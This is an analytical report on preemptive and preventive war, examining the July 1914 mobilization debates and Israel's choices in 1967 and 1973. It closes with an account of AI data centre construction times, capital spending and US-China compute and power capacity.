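Germany was the only country whose mobilization included an attack. Other armies could mobilize and then wait. In 1912, Austria-Hungary secretly mobilized in Galicia, on the Russian border, and no war followed. Russian intelligence missed that mobilization, and the Russian command was determined not to miss another. If the German army had also been able to mobilize and wait, diplomats would have had some time after Russia ordered mobilization on 30 July 1914. Because the German army could not wait, any mobilization that forced Germany to mobilize would start a war.

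### A mistaken faith in attack

Van Evera attributes most of this to a single false belief, which he calls the cult of the offensive. Europe's armies thought that the attacker had the advantage and that wars would be short, even though machine guns, barbed wire and railways had made defence much stronger.

One of his examples is a calculation by Ferdinand Foch, later the Allied commander, meant to prove that better guns favour the attacker. Suppose 2,000 men attack 1,000, and each man fires once a minute. The attackers fire 1,000 more bullets a minute than the defenders. If everyone can fire ten times a minute, the difference grows to 10,000. But the ratio is still two to one, and Foch left out the fact that the defenders are lying in a trench while the attackers walk towards them. Faster fire therefore does the attackers far more harm.

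Van Evera argues that if leaders had understood the strength of defence, they would not have cared much about losing a day. Germany could have mobilized without attacking, and Russia could have mobilized on one frontier without fearing for the other. In his account, preemption required three conditions at once: leaders believed that a short lead could be decisive, they believed that a mobilization could be hidden for a day or two, and reserve armies grew quickly. He concludes from these only that the war was "in some modest measure preemptive".

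In the same issue of *International Security*, the political scientist Jack Snyder put more of the blame on the armies as organizations, which had their own reasons to prefer offensive plans and had escaped civilian control.

The course of the war only partly supports the idea that the advantage of speed was an illusion. Germany did not win quickly, but in its opening advance it took most of Belgium and a large part of northern France, and it held them for four years. Van Evera attributes this near-success to an equally foolish French plan, which sent the French army into Alsace-Lorraine when it should have stayed on the defensive. Even so, Joffre was right that France could lose a great deal of land in the opening weeks, though these early gains did not decide the outcome of the war.

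Lieber (2007), in *The New History of World War I*, rejects the whole explanation in Germany's case. He argues that German leaders went to war with "eyes wide open" to dominate the continent, knowing that the fighting would almost certainly be "long and bloody". In his view, they did not misjudge modern war, lose control of events, or attack because they feared that their enemies would move first.

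The evidence on whether Germans expected a quick victory is mixed. The Kaiser told departing troops in early August that they would be home before the leaves fell, and the Bavarian ambassador in Berlin reported that the general staff expected to beat France within four weeks. Trachtenberg summarizes contrary evidence that the historian Stig Förster gathered from the general staff. Moltke had predicted a war that would leave the German people "utterly exhausted, even if we should be victorious". Staff studies had found that the German army could not surround and destroy the French army as the Schlieffen Plan intended. When the Austrian chief of staff asked Moltke in May 1914 what he would do if things went badly in the west, Moltke shrugged and said he would do what he could.

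Moltke's private doubts are better evidence of what he believed than a speech to departing soldiers, but they do not show that he expected four years of war. The historian Lothar Burchardt, whom Förster cites, found only that Moltke and some other important officers had in mind a war of perhaps two years. Germany had made few economic preparations for a long war, and Förster finds it hard to understand why men who feared one neither prepared for it nor tried to avoid it.

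Snyder replied to Lieber in the exchange *Defensive Realism and the "New" History of World War I* (Snyder and Lieber, 2008). Defenders of the older view could answer that a general who expects a long war can still care about the first week. If Moltke doubted that he could beat France, he had even more reason to want Liège before the Belgians were ready. Lieber's evidence therefore weakens the claim that Germans believed in easy victory more than the claim that they felt pressed for time. His denial that they feared being second also leaves out Russia and France, whose mobilizations are the main part of Van Evera's case for preemption.

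### Did leaders lose control?

Trachtenberg is one of the historians who reject Taylor's claim about the timetables. In a 1990–91 article, he argued that political leaders kept control and understood what mobilization meant. In the 2017 forum, he emphasized the preparations Russia ordered on 24 and 25 July. The Russians tried to hide these preparations, which they would hardly have done if they had thought them harmless. A Russian document from November 1912 had recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while the army got ready. On 30 July, the French urged Russia to announce that it was slowing its preparations for the sake of peace, but to continue them anyway.

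He also offers an explanation for the German generals' impatience. Their intelligence service was following Russia's preparations closely, as the historian Ulrich Trumpener showed in 1976, and those preparations were undermining the plan the generals relied on. On this reading, they were responding to Russia's actions and not only to a timetable.

A good reply to Trachtenberg is that a settlement seemed possible at the very end. Bethmann was pressing Austria-Hungary to negotiate, and on 29 July Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, told Germany that mediation could win the Austrians real satisfaction from Serbia. Two days later Grey was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stand aside if they refused a reasonable German proposal, but by then Russia had mobilized and there was no time left. Trachtenberg grants most of this, including that the Russian order cut the diplomacy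 short. But the diplomacy had become serious only because armies were moving. Until 29 July German leaders thought Russia was bluffing, and its partial mobilization persuaded Bethmann that it was not.

The political scientist Jack Levy, writing at the same time as Trachtenberg in 1990–91, tried to separate what leaders wanted from what they were free to do. He concluded that the alliances, the leaders' interests and each state's domestic problems had already made war likely on the day of the assassination. Leaders had a little room to manoeuvre, and less each day as the crisis went on. This is compatible with Trachtenberg's claim that they knew what they were doing, since people can choose knowingly even as their options get worse.

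Later work has tended to treat the decisions as deliberate. Herwig (2011), in *“Military Doomsday Machine”?*, finds that decision makers in every capital recognized the dangers, and that small groups of men chose war as a matter of realpolitik. Lebow, in *Lessons of World War I*, suggests that the participants might have described their decisions differently because leaders tend to exaggerate the constraints on themselves and the freedom of everyone else. A minister who claims in his memoirs that he had no choice may therefore be sincere but mistaken.

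A comparison with earlier crises is also evidence against the claim that mobilization timetables caused the war. Levy and Mulligan (2021), in *Why 1914 but Not Before?*, ask why the crises of 1905, 1908–9, 1911 and 1912–13 did not lead to a war between the great powers under similar conditions. Part of their answer is that power and alliances in the Balkans had shifted. Railways and reserve armies had been there throughout, much as Fearon observed of military technology, so they cannot explain on their own why the war came in 1914. They may still explain why the crisis moved so quickly once it began.

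If Trachtenberg is right, "war by timetable" is a weak lesson even for 1914. Governments that took a known risk needed a better bargain, or more fear of the consequences, at least as much as they needed slower mobilization. Van Evera lends this some support when he notes that Germany apparently decided to attack when it learned of Russia's partial mobilization, before it knew of the general one. By his account, the inflexible Russian plan was enough to cause the war but not necessary for it.

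### Fear of Russia's growth

Russia's military buildup gave Germany a reason to fight regardless of who mobilized first that week. In 1913 and 1914 Russia adopted a programme to enlarge its peacetime army by 40 per cent and its officer corps by 29 per cent over four years. It was also building railways in Poland that would bring its troops to the German border sooner, which directly threatened the Schlieffen Plan.

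On 18 July, shortly before the crisis became acute, Jagow wrote that Russia would be ready to fight in a few years and would then crush Germany by the number of its soldiers. He added that he did not want a preventive war, but "if the conflict should offer itself, we ought not to shirk ...". Jagow later recalled that Moltke had asked him in May 1914 for a policy aimed at provoking a war soon, while Germany could still win. During the war, Bethmann admitted that "in a certain sense it was a preventive war", since the soldiers had told him that Germany could still fight without being defeated, but in two years would no longer be able to.

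Some of this testimony is weaker than it looks, because Jagow was recalling a conversation after Germany had lost and Bethmann had reason to blame the army. But Jagow wrote his letter in July 1914, and Austrian ministers were saying similar things that month. The historians Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte still deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war. Otte believes Bethmann was trying to keep Austria's quarrel with Serbia from spreading.

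Historians also dispute whether Germany's fear of a rearmed Russia was reasonable. Stephen Schuker, another contributor to *New Light on 1914?*, points out that German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Robert Jervis, who introduces the forum, thinks their worry was not unreasonable. One alternative to war was for Germany to spend more on its armed forces. Niall Ferguson has argued that it could have afforded to, since it was spending only 3.5 per cent of its national income on them, but that its political system could not raise the money.

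Trachtenberg finds preventive thinking in Paris as well. On 30 July General de Castelnau, the second-ranking officer in the French army, wrote that France would never have a better strategic opportunity. On 6 August, with the war under way, President Raymond Poincaré thought the worst outcome would be for Germany to accept an American offer of mediation, because mediation would leave Germany as strong as before. Dale Copeland answers that the resemblance is superficial, because Germany wanted a continental war while it could still win one, whereas Russia and France mobilized because they thought a German attack was only days away. Schuker adds that talk of preventive war in France and Russia came mainly from soldiers, who had little power over policy.

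In Copeland's account, Germany was acting preventively, in this report's terms, while Russia and France were preparing for an attack they considered imminent. Their reasoning resembled preemption, although neither intended to strike first that week. For Copeland, the order in which Germany and Russia mobilized matters little, because Germany would still have wanted war if Russia had waited.

The two motives also reinforced each other. Russian officers knew that Germans were talking about a preventive war, and Yanushkevich later said Russia had mobilized against Germany as well as Austria-Hungary because Germany was longing to fight while Russia's armaments programme was unfinished. Germany's fear of how strong Russia would be by 1917 therefore gave Russia a reason to fear war within a week. Russia's mobilization then gave Moltke an immediate danger to add to the distant one. A crisis can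 therefore look like a contest of speed in its last days even if a slower shift in power was its main cause.

### The lessons people draw

Jervis observes that historians still cannot tell the leaders of 1914 what they should have done to avoid the war. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* describes each consensus of the past century as "fragile and short-lived". Levy and Vasquez, in *The Outbreak of the First World War*, quote the historian Paul Kennedy's complaint that the war offers enough data to support any hypothesis a strategist brings to it. Strategists have nevertheless taken these lessons from it:

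- Once armies mobilize to a timetable, governments may run out of time to negotiate.
- A belief that the attacker has the advantage can make a few days seem decisive, even if the belief is false.
- A country should be able to make its forces ready without attacking, and to do so on one front at a time.
- Political leaders should know what their own war plans commit them to before a crisis begins.
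- A state that expects to grow weaker may choose to fight while it still has a chance of winning.
- Military preparations can convince a rival that a threat is serious, but they can also convince it that war is coming anyway.
- Warnings and offers of compromise have to come before the armies move.

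## 1967 and 1973: one side strikes first, the other time it waits

In June 1967 Israel attacked Egypt, although its leaders could not be sure that Egypt was about to attack. In October 1973 a trusted spy told Israel's leaders that Egypt and Syria were 99 per cent certain to attack that day, but they waited. Israel had the same main enemies and the same defence minister in both crises, so the two decisions are easier to compare with each other than with any made in 1914.

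In both wars, Israel also had a small population and relied on calling up reservists quickly. RAND's *Striking First*, which has case studies of both wars, explains that a surprise attack could catch most of the army at home, while a long call-up took workers out of the economy. Before 1967 Israel also had little land it could give up while it mobilized. Its planners therefore preferred to strike first and fight on the enemy's territory.

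### Three weeks of waiting in 1967

The crisis of 1967 began on 13 May, when the Soviet Union falsely told Egypt that Israel had massed ten to twelve brigades to invade Syria. Israel and Syria had already been clashing along their border, and on 7 April Israeli pilots had shot down six Syrian fighters, some of them over Damascus. President Gamal Abdel Nasser of Egypt sent his chief of staff to check the Soviet claim. The chief of staff reported on 15 May that he had seen nothing to confirm it, but by then Egyptian troops were already moving into Sinai.

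Nasser was under pressure from other Arab governments. Syria wanted him to honour a defence treaty, and Jordan accused him of hiding behind the United Nations peacekeepers who had stood between Egypt and Israel since the war of 1956. He told the peacekeepers to leave, and on 22 May he announced that he would close the Straits of Tiran, Israel's outlet to the Red Sea. Israel considered closing the straits a reason to go to war, and Nasser put the chance of war after that at more than half.

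Yitzhak Rabin, the Israeli chief of staff, wanted to call up many reservists as soon as he heard about the troops in Sinai. He hoped this would deter Egypt, and he wanted an army ready if it did not. Prime Minister Levi Eshkol refused because he feared that a call-up would provoke a war before diplomacy had a chance. Eshkol agreed to a limited call-up several days later.

Then Israel waited, mostly because of the United States. In 1956 Israel had attacked Egypt together with Britain and France, and American pressure had forced it to give back nearly all the land it took. In 1967 Washington again warned Israel not to attack, and offered to organize an international fleet to reopen the straits. Few countries wanted to join the fleet, and it could not have removed the Egyptian army from Sinai.

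Waiting became harder to sustain as the reservists' morale and the economy both suffered. Eshkol himself thought that the first five minutes of a war would be decisive and that the question was "who will attack the other's airfields first". When the foreign minister came back from Washington with another warning, one minister asked whether Israel should let the enemy strike first just to prove who had started the war.

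By early June the Americans seemed unlikely to help much but also unlikely to object, which some historians call a "yellow light". Moshe Dayan, who favoured attacking at once, became defence minister on 1 June. The next day he expanded the planned war's limited aim to the complete destruction of Egypt's armed forces. On 4 June the cabinet voted to attack.

Israel has not always sounded out Washington so carefully. *A Surprise Out of Zion* (Bass, 2015) compares four times Israeli prime ministers chose to strike first, and finds that the 1956 attack surprised the Eisenhower administration and the 1981 Osirak raid surprised the Reagan administration.

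### How an hour decided the war

On the morning of 5 June, all but twelve of Israel's roughly 200 working jets took off for Egypt. According to the University of Michigan's *Operation Focus*, the pilots flew low through gaps in Egypt's radar cover, and most came in from the Mediterranean, a direction the Egyptians did not expect.

Israeli jets bombed the runways as well as the aircraft. An eyewitness quoted in the Center for Israel Education's *June 1967 War Begins* saw three pairs of jets bomb the beginning, middle and end of one runway within a couple of minutes. Aircraft that survived the first bombs could not take off from a bombed runway, so they became targets for the next wave. Israel destroyed 204 Egyptian aircraft in the first hour. By the end of the day Egypt had lost 80 per cent of its bombers and 55 per cent of its fighters, and Israel had lost 19 planes.

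Dayan ordered ground troops into Sinai an hour after the air attack. In open desert, tanks and supply trucks have few places to hide from aircraft, and the Egyptian army no longer had an air force to protect it. The loss of so many air bases and command centres had also demoralized Egypt's high command. Israel's pilots were free to attack Syria's air force, which they largely destroyed in the same way. In less than a week Israel took Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank and the Golan Heights.

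The plan was a gamble, since twelve jets could hardly have defended Israel's cities if it had failed. Michael Oren writes in The Free Press that Egyptian tanks might have reached Tel Aviv if Eshkol waited, but a failed first strike would have left Israel defenceless, and no country would have come to its aid.

### Was Egypt about to attack?

Nasser probably did not intend to start a war. The historian Avi Shlaim, quoted by RAND, writes that commentators generally agree that Nasser "neither wanted nor planned to go to war" and that his brinkmanship got out of hand. David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, said at the time that Nasser was trying to avoid a war.

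Many Israeli leaders did expect an attack, however, which is enough to make Israel's strike preemptive. They were especially worried about the reactor at Dimona, where Israel was secretly developing nuclear weapons. Nasser had threatened war if Israel got the bomb, and Egyptian aircraft had flown over the site twice to photograph it. A Carnegie Council article on models for striking first treats June 1967 as the only preemptive attack that was clearly right.

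But Israel also wanted the straits open, and it thought its enemies would stop fearing it if it let Nasser's move stand. Dayan's enlarged war aim also went well beyond heading off an attack that month. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes 1967 as a preemptive strike that opened a preventive war, which seems more accurate than either term alone.

The timing supports a mixed explanation. If Israel had been moved only by the fear of being hit first, it would have had nearly as much reason to strike in the last week of May as on 5 June. Between those dates, the American attitude softened, Dayan joined the cabinet, and the cost of keeping the reservists under arms kept rising.

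The victory changed Israel's position in ways that mattered six years later. France stopped selling it weapons, which left it entirely dependent on the United States for arms imports. The Soviet Union rebuilt the armies Israel had beaten, and by October 1968 Egypt's forces were better equipped than before the war. But Israel now held Sinai, so an Egyptian army would have to cross the Suez Canal and a desert before it reached an Israeli town.

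### False alarms before 1973

Anwar Sadat, who succeeded Nasser in 1970, threatened war so often that Israeli leaders stopped taking him seriously. He called 1971 the "year of decision", and it passed without a war. In July 1972 he announced that he was expelling the roughly 15,000 Soviet advisers in Egypt. He wanted them gone because he saw them as a constraint on his war plans, but outside observers concluded that he had given up on fighting, since their departure weakened Egypt's air defences.

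Israel's leaders took some notice of the danger. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, mounting intelligence reports led Prime Minister Golda Meir to call a meeting on 1 December of that year. Dayan told the meeting that Egypt planned to resume fighting early in 1973, though he expected local shooting along the canal rather than a full-scale war.

More warnings came in the spring. Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, briefed Meir and others on 24 April, according to minutes reported by The Jerusalem Post. Israel raised its army's readiness, but no attack came. The alert was expensive, and it made the next one harder to justify, because Zeira had thought war unlikely and had apparently been right. But no one could know from the quiet summer whether the alert had been unnecessary or had deterred Sadat.

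In the autumn of 1973 Egypt massed troops near the canal during one of its regular large exercises, and Israeli analysts took the troops for part of the exercise. They explained Syria's build-up as fear of Israel, whose pilots had recently shot down several Syrian planes. They also assumed that Syria would not fight without Egypt, so if they misjudged Egypt, they would misjudge Syria too. Until the night before the war, Israeli intelligence called an attack "improbable" or "highly improbable".

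Several events then occurred too close together to explain away. The families of Soviet advisers suddenly left Cairo and Damascus, and Soviet ships left Egyptian waters. Aerial photographs taken on 4 October showed how the Arab armies had deployed. The same day, a highly placed Egyptian source warned that war was imminent.

### The morning of 6 October

At ten to four in the morning, Meir's military secretary woke her with a message from Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Zamir had gone to London to meet the Egyptian source, Ashraf Marwan, who told him that Egypt and Syria would attack that day. Egypt would bombard Israeli positions, cross the canal and try to take a strip about ten kilometres wide. Marwan was 99 per cent sure, because Sadat could still change his mind with his "finger on the button", in the Israel State Archives' translation of Zamir's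 telegram. *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, the archives' hour-by-hour account, describes what Meir did next.

Marwan had said the attack would come before dark. As the message passed through the Israeli leadership, this somehow became six in the evening, so ministers thought they had four more hours than they did.

At five past eight Meir met Dayan, Zeira, two other ministers and David Elazar, who was now chief of staff. Elazar asked for permission to strike first. According to the minutes quoted in Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War*, he said this would give Israel "a huge advantage and save many lives". He said he could destroy the Syrian air force at noon and then attack the missiles that protected the Syrian army against aircraft. JTA reported that he later said he had also recommended a strike on Egypt, but the minutes Ynet quotes deal with targets in Syria.

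Dayan opposed him, saying that Israel could not attack "even five minutes beforehand" because the world would call it the aggressor. For the same reason, he wanted to call up only 50,000 to 60,000 reservists. Elazar wanted 200,000, arguing that critics would blame Israel whatever the number and that a large call-up might show the Arabs they had lost the advantage of surprise. Zeira still doubted there would be a war at all, because he believed the Egyptians and Syrians knew they would lose.

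Meir said a first strike was "very tempting, but this is not 1967". She leaned towards Elazar on the call-up, though accounts differ on how far. RAND describes a compromise of 100,000 to 120,000 men, while Ynet reports that Dayan agreed by the end of the meeting that Elazar should call up the whole reserve.

She expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days. Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors never to let Israel be accused of starting a war. Washington was also not yet convinced that an attack was coming, and if Israel struck first, Egypt and Syria could claim self-defense.

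At a quarter past ten Meir promised the American ambassador that Israel would not strike first. Kissinger passed the promise on to the Soviets and the Egyptians and told Israel's representative in Washington that it was now a commitment. If Egypt and Syria had been arming out of fear of Israel, as Israeli analysts had thought Syria was, the promise might have stopped them. But Sadat had decided on war because Israel had rejected his offers of peace in return for the land it took in 1967, and a promise not to attack did not address that.

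The sirens sounded at two in the afternoon, while the cabinet was still arguing about what to do if only Egypt opened fire. Meir said, "So they did surprise us, after all."

### What waiting cost and what it brought

That evening Israel's leaders thought they were winning. Elazar told the cabinet that his troops had repelled the Syrian attacks, and at half past one in the morning the deputy prime minister, Yigal Allon, described the day to Kissinger as "satisfactory". These reports were mostly wrong, because communications between the front and the capital had broken down. The Egyptians had crossed the canal and were digging in on the Israeli side, protected by their missiles. The Syrians retook parts of the Golan Heights. According to Ynet, records that the Israeli army's archive later released show that some military leaders feared for the survival of the state.

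Israel recovered and had driven deep into both Egypt and Syria by the time the fighting stopped. RAND nevertheless concludes that refusing to strike first led to a longer war and more Israeli casualties. It is less clear that a strike would have stopped the canal crossing or saved the Golan positions. Much of the early damage occurred because misjudgements in the previous weeks had left so few troops at the front, and an air strike at noon on 6 October could not have put the reservists in place by two o'clock.

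By not striking first, Israel kept its claim on American help. According to Israel State Archives' *Forming the War Cabinet*, Kissinger said early on 7 October that the United States would draw out the UN Security Council debate as long as it could, to give Israel time to push the attackers back. Allon had just reminded him by telegram that Israel had held back "for political reasons" he knew about. Tsoref, in *Golda Meir’s Leadership in the Yom Kippur War*, sees the refusal to strike as a sign that Meir's aims were as much political as military. Meir wanted Israel to come out of the war in a position that would secure its existence later.

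Elazar continued to believe that a first strike might have saved many lives. RAND thinks that waiting made sense, because Egypt and Syria wanted only limited gains and Israel had enough land to absorb an attack. Both views can be right. In a shorter war, Israel would have needed fewer American weapons, but it would still have needed American support in the negotiations afterwards and for years to come.

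The Israeli public was angrier about the surprise than about Meir's refusal to strike. In an interim report in April 1974, a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court, called for the removal of Elazar, Zeira and four other officers. Elazar, who had asked for both the first strike and the largest call-up, therefore lost his job. The commission did not judge whether Meir and Dayan were to blame as ministers, and the Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* shows that the cabinet discussed this omission. Meir resigned later that month after a public outcry.

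### Why a first strike was worth less in 1973

Israel struck first in 1967 and waited in 1973 because what it stood to gain and lose by striking first had changed. Certainty about the enemy's plans does not explain the difference, since Israel had better evidence of an attack in 1973 than in 1967.

| | June 1967 | October 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decide | About three weeks | About ten hours after the firm warning |
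| Israel's reservists | In position | Mostly at home until that morning |
| Main targets | Aircraft exposed on airfields | Aircraft and a belt of air-defence missiles |
| Land to fall back on | Very little | Sinai and the Golan Heights |
| American attitude | Opposed, then tolerant | Opposed |
| Decision | Strike | Wait |

In 1967 Egypt's aircraft were the most important targets, and Israel could hit nearly all of them in a morning. By 1973 Egypt had dispersed and sheltered its aircraft. The Egyptian and Syrian armies also had missiles that could shoot down Israeli planes over the battlefield, so destroying an air force would no longer have given Israel control of the sky.

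Elazar's timetable for Syria illustrates the difficulty. He planned to destroy the air force at noon and then the missiles, so that his pilots could attack the Syrian army freely if it moved at five. Ynet's translation has him needing "another 30 hours" for the missiles, which cannot be right if he expected to be free of them by five, though three hours would fit. Even three hours was too long, because the Syrians attacked at two. If Israel had carried out the plan, most of the Syrian missiles would probably still have been working when the Syrian tanks advanced.

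Israel's army was also readier to attack in 1967 than in 1973. Dayan could send troops into Sinai an hour after the air attack of 1967 because they had been waiting for days. In 1973 Elazar did not expect to counter-attack for two or three days. A first strike is worth much less if the army can't follow it up for days.

After 1967, Israel's air force planned on striking first again, although political leaders had warned that they might not be able to allow it. The German general staff had made a similar mistake before 1914, when it prepared only one way to begin a war.

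Israel's victory in 1967 partly explains why it waited in 1973. The victory gave Israel land that made waiting bearable, and it led to the loss of France as an arms supplier, which made it riskier to anger the United States. Egypt and Syria also learned from their defeat what they needed to protect.

### How often do countries preempt?

Preemptive wars seem to be rare. In 1995 the political scientist Dan Reiter searched the wars since the Napoleonic era for preemptive ones and found three: the First World War, China's attack on United Nations forces in Korea, and the Six-Day War of 1967.

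As RAND summarizes his explanation, leaders know that a crisis could push both sides into a war neither wants, so they use diplomacy to get out of it. Governments also dislike being seen as the attacker. And a country planning to attack usually hides it, so its victim seldom learns enough in time to strike first. The last two points fit 1973 well. Egypt and Syria hid their preparations until the final days, and by then Meir was more afraid of being blamed for starting the war than of letting the other side strike first.

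Three cases are very few to build on, and people dispute two of them. Scott Sagan has argued that the powers went to war in 1914 more to keep their commitments to allies than to strike first. Israel had several motives in 1967. Van Evera, by contrast, argues that Reiter's list is too short, and that even a few such wars matter if they are as destructive as the First World War.

A count of wars also leaves out the crises in which leaders felt the same temptation and resisted it. Three wars would be a frightening rate if striking first had offered a large advantage in only ten crises, but a reassuring one if it had done so in 300. Reiter's total would be three either way, so it doesn't show how often such crises lead to war.

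Lindley (2006), in *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, counts a broader category of war and reaches a much higher figure. He searched the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 for those in which a country content with the existing order attacked one that wanted to change it. He treats these as preemptive or preventive, since a contented country has little other reason to attack. His best estimate is that they make up 29 per cent of the total, with a range of 19 to 33 per cent depending on how he codes them. On average, the attackers had less than half the power of their targets, which suggests that many were desperate.

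Lindley cannot separate preemption from prevention, because his data do not record how close the feared attack was. Together they account for 29 per cent of his 79 wars, or about 23. If Reiter is even roughly right that only three wars were preemptive, about twenty of Lindley's were preventive. Lindley and Reiter used different rules, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that countries have gone to war over a rival's future strength far more often than over an attack they expected within days.

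### What strategists take from the two wars

- Striking first is most tempting when one quick blow can destroy the forces that the enemy most needs, and much less so when those forces are dispersed and defended.
- After several alarms that come to nothing, leaders are slower to act on a real one.
- A government can have good evidence of an attack and still explain it away if it is convinced that the enemy would be foolish to fight.
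- A country that relies on reservists cannot stay fully mobilized for long, so the cost of readiness can push it either to attack or to stand down too early.
- A country that depends on a powerful ally may have to accept the first blow in order to keep that ally's support.

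## How the AI buildup proceeds

In 1914 an army could multiply its strength in about two weeks by calling up reservists. An AI company that wants several times more computing power has to find land and electricity, put up buildings and fill them with chips. Some of these steps have sped up a great deal since 2024, but all still take longer than two weeks.

### How long a large data centre takes

Lovely (2026) reports in *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* that building the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months in most American markets. The average wait for electricity in the United States is four years, so power delays more projects than construction does.

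Much of the public data on these sites comes from Epoch AI, a non-profit research institute that tracks them through satellite images, building permits and company statements. GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026) reports that the sites in Epoch's database take between just over one year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. After Epoch AI sees that a building has a roof, it normally allows another 150 days for the company to install and connect the computers.

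A company in a hurry can build faster. Elon Musk's company xAI reportedly built its Colossus 1 cluster in 122 days after hearing that the job would take two years, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. The first two buildings of Stargate Abilene, OpenAI's site in Texas, were running within 12 months. But Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that later buildings there fell behind schedule and the site went offline for days at a time during its first winter. Even 122 days is about thirty times the longest lead Van Evera thinks a state could have gained in 1914 by mobilizing first.

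The finished sites are enormous. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) measures them by the electrical power available to their computers, in megawatts (MW):

| Site | Capacity in November 2026 | Planned capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,037 MW | 1,925 MW in 2028 |
| Colossus 2 | 946 MW | 1,531 MW in 2027 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | 824 MW | Not among the five largest planned |
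| Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | Not among the three largest | 2,263 MW in 2028 |

For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch expects about 80 per cent of its estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. New Carlisle's lead over Abilene is smaller than this factor, so the order of the top three is uncertain.

The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. The record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months, presumably because newer chips do more with the same electricity. The compute used to train the most advanced models has grown faster still, about fivefold a year.

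Training compute grows about fivefold a year, which is very fast for an industry but very slow compared with a mobilization. At that rate it grows by about 2 per cent in four days and 6 per cent in two weeks, so if a rival's programme gets a four-day start, almost nothing will have changed by the time anyone notices.

The growth is less smooth at any one site, because capacity arrives a building at a time. Epoch measures capacity in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would do the same work. Abilene had about 250,000 from December 2025 to March 2026, and by late May it had twice as many. A foreign government that watched only Abilene might think it had seen a sudden surge.

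None of these surges has decided the AI race so far. According to Epoch AI, the record for the largest site by computing capacity passed between sites belonging to Amazon, Microsoft and Meta six times between June 2025 and May 2026. Meta once held it for less than four weeks. Whichever company held the record, the others kept building. A race between countries could go differently, but the American firms have shown that a company can lose the lead in computing capacity for a few weeks and regain it.

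Growth in compute may also slow. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that companies used to rent the small amounts of compute they needed, then had to buy tens of thousands of chips, and now have to build new data centres and expand chip factories. Each step takes longer to plan than the last. Companies can also expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and decide after each whether the results justify another.

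### What it costs and what it earns

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, up from $224 billion in 2024, according to Quartz (2026). As of April, they planned to spend as much as $725 billion in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026).

The plans have changed a little since then. By the autumn Amazon expected to spend $220 billion and Google's parent company, Alphabet, $200 billion, while Microsoft had cut its forecast from $175 billion to $170 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* (2026). LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts Meta's figure at about $150 billion. The four companies' figures total about $740 billion, 79 per cent more than in 2025. Not all of it goes to AI, though Amazon's chief executive,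 Andy Jassy, has said that most of his company's spending does.

Most of the spending on a data centre comes before it opens, and the centre can then earn some of that money back, whereas reservists waiting at the front, like Israel's in 1967, cost money every week and earn nothing. Amazon's cloud business, which rents out computing power, had sales of $46 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 39 per cent more than a year earlier. According to City AM's *Big Tech results*, Microsoft's AI products were bringing in revenue at a rate of $37 billion a year in April, more than double the rate of the year before. Google's cloud business had more than $460 billion of signed contracts that it had not yet turned into revenue.

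Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, says that running models for customers already brings in well over half of the company's AI cloud revenue. Many American chips are therefore being used to serve customers, so a foreign government can't use the total number of chips to measure an effort to build superintelligence.

The buildup is still straining the companies' finances. Amazon spent $7.6 billion more cash than it generated in the third quarter. In June, Epoch estimated that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. The five borrowed $218 billion on the bond market in the first nine months of the year. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend up to $1.163 trillion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short.

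The disadvantages of waiting pushed Israel towards attacking in 1967, but a cloud company whose investors lose patience borrows and builds less. An attack on China would not improve the company's cash flow. NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns* reports that some companies that run data centres have already said they could slow their spending if necessary.

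The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* estimates that opening a 100 MW American data centre a year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over the life of the site. That is only a little over 5 per cent of the site's total value, and it gives the owner a reason to speed up the electricity connection.

Investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4 per cent of American GDP in early 2026, twice its earlier share, compared with the 3.5 per cent of national income that Germany was spending on its armed forces before 1914. As long as customers pay for much of the computing, neither side in the standoff faces the endless burden that Eisenhower worried about in 1953. Both would face it if the AI market collapsed and their governments kept building out of fear of each other.

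### China has more power and fewer chips

Chinese companies build data centres at much the same pace. Huawei began clearing land at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, in October 2023. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the first building was running by June 2025, 20 months later. A second followed in May 2026 and a third in August, which brought the site to 170 MW and about 81,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch expects it to reach 351 MW in early 2028.

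Epoch estimates that Horinger has about 18 per cent as much power as Colossus 2 but only 7 per cent as much computing capacity. Huawei's chips therefore provide much less computing capacity per megawatt. Epoch also tracks a larger Chinese site, Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, which had about 130,000 H100 equivalents in January 2026. The leading American sites have around a million.

Electricity limits China much less than it limits the United States. In a report on American energy policy, the AI developer Anthropic says that China added over 400 gigawatts of power to its grid in one year, while the United States added several dozen. Epoch expects American AI data centres to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts would be about 5 per cent of American generating capacity and 2.5 per cent of China's.

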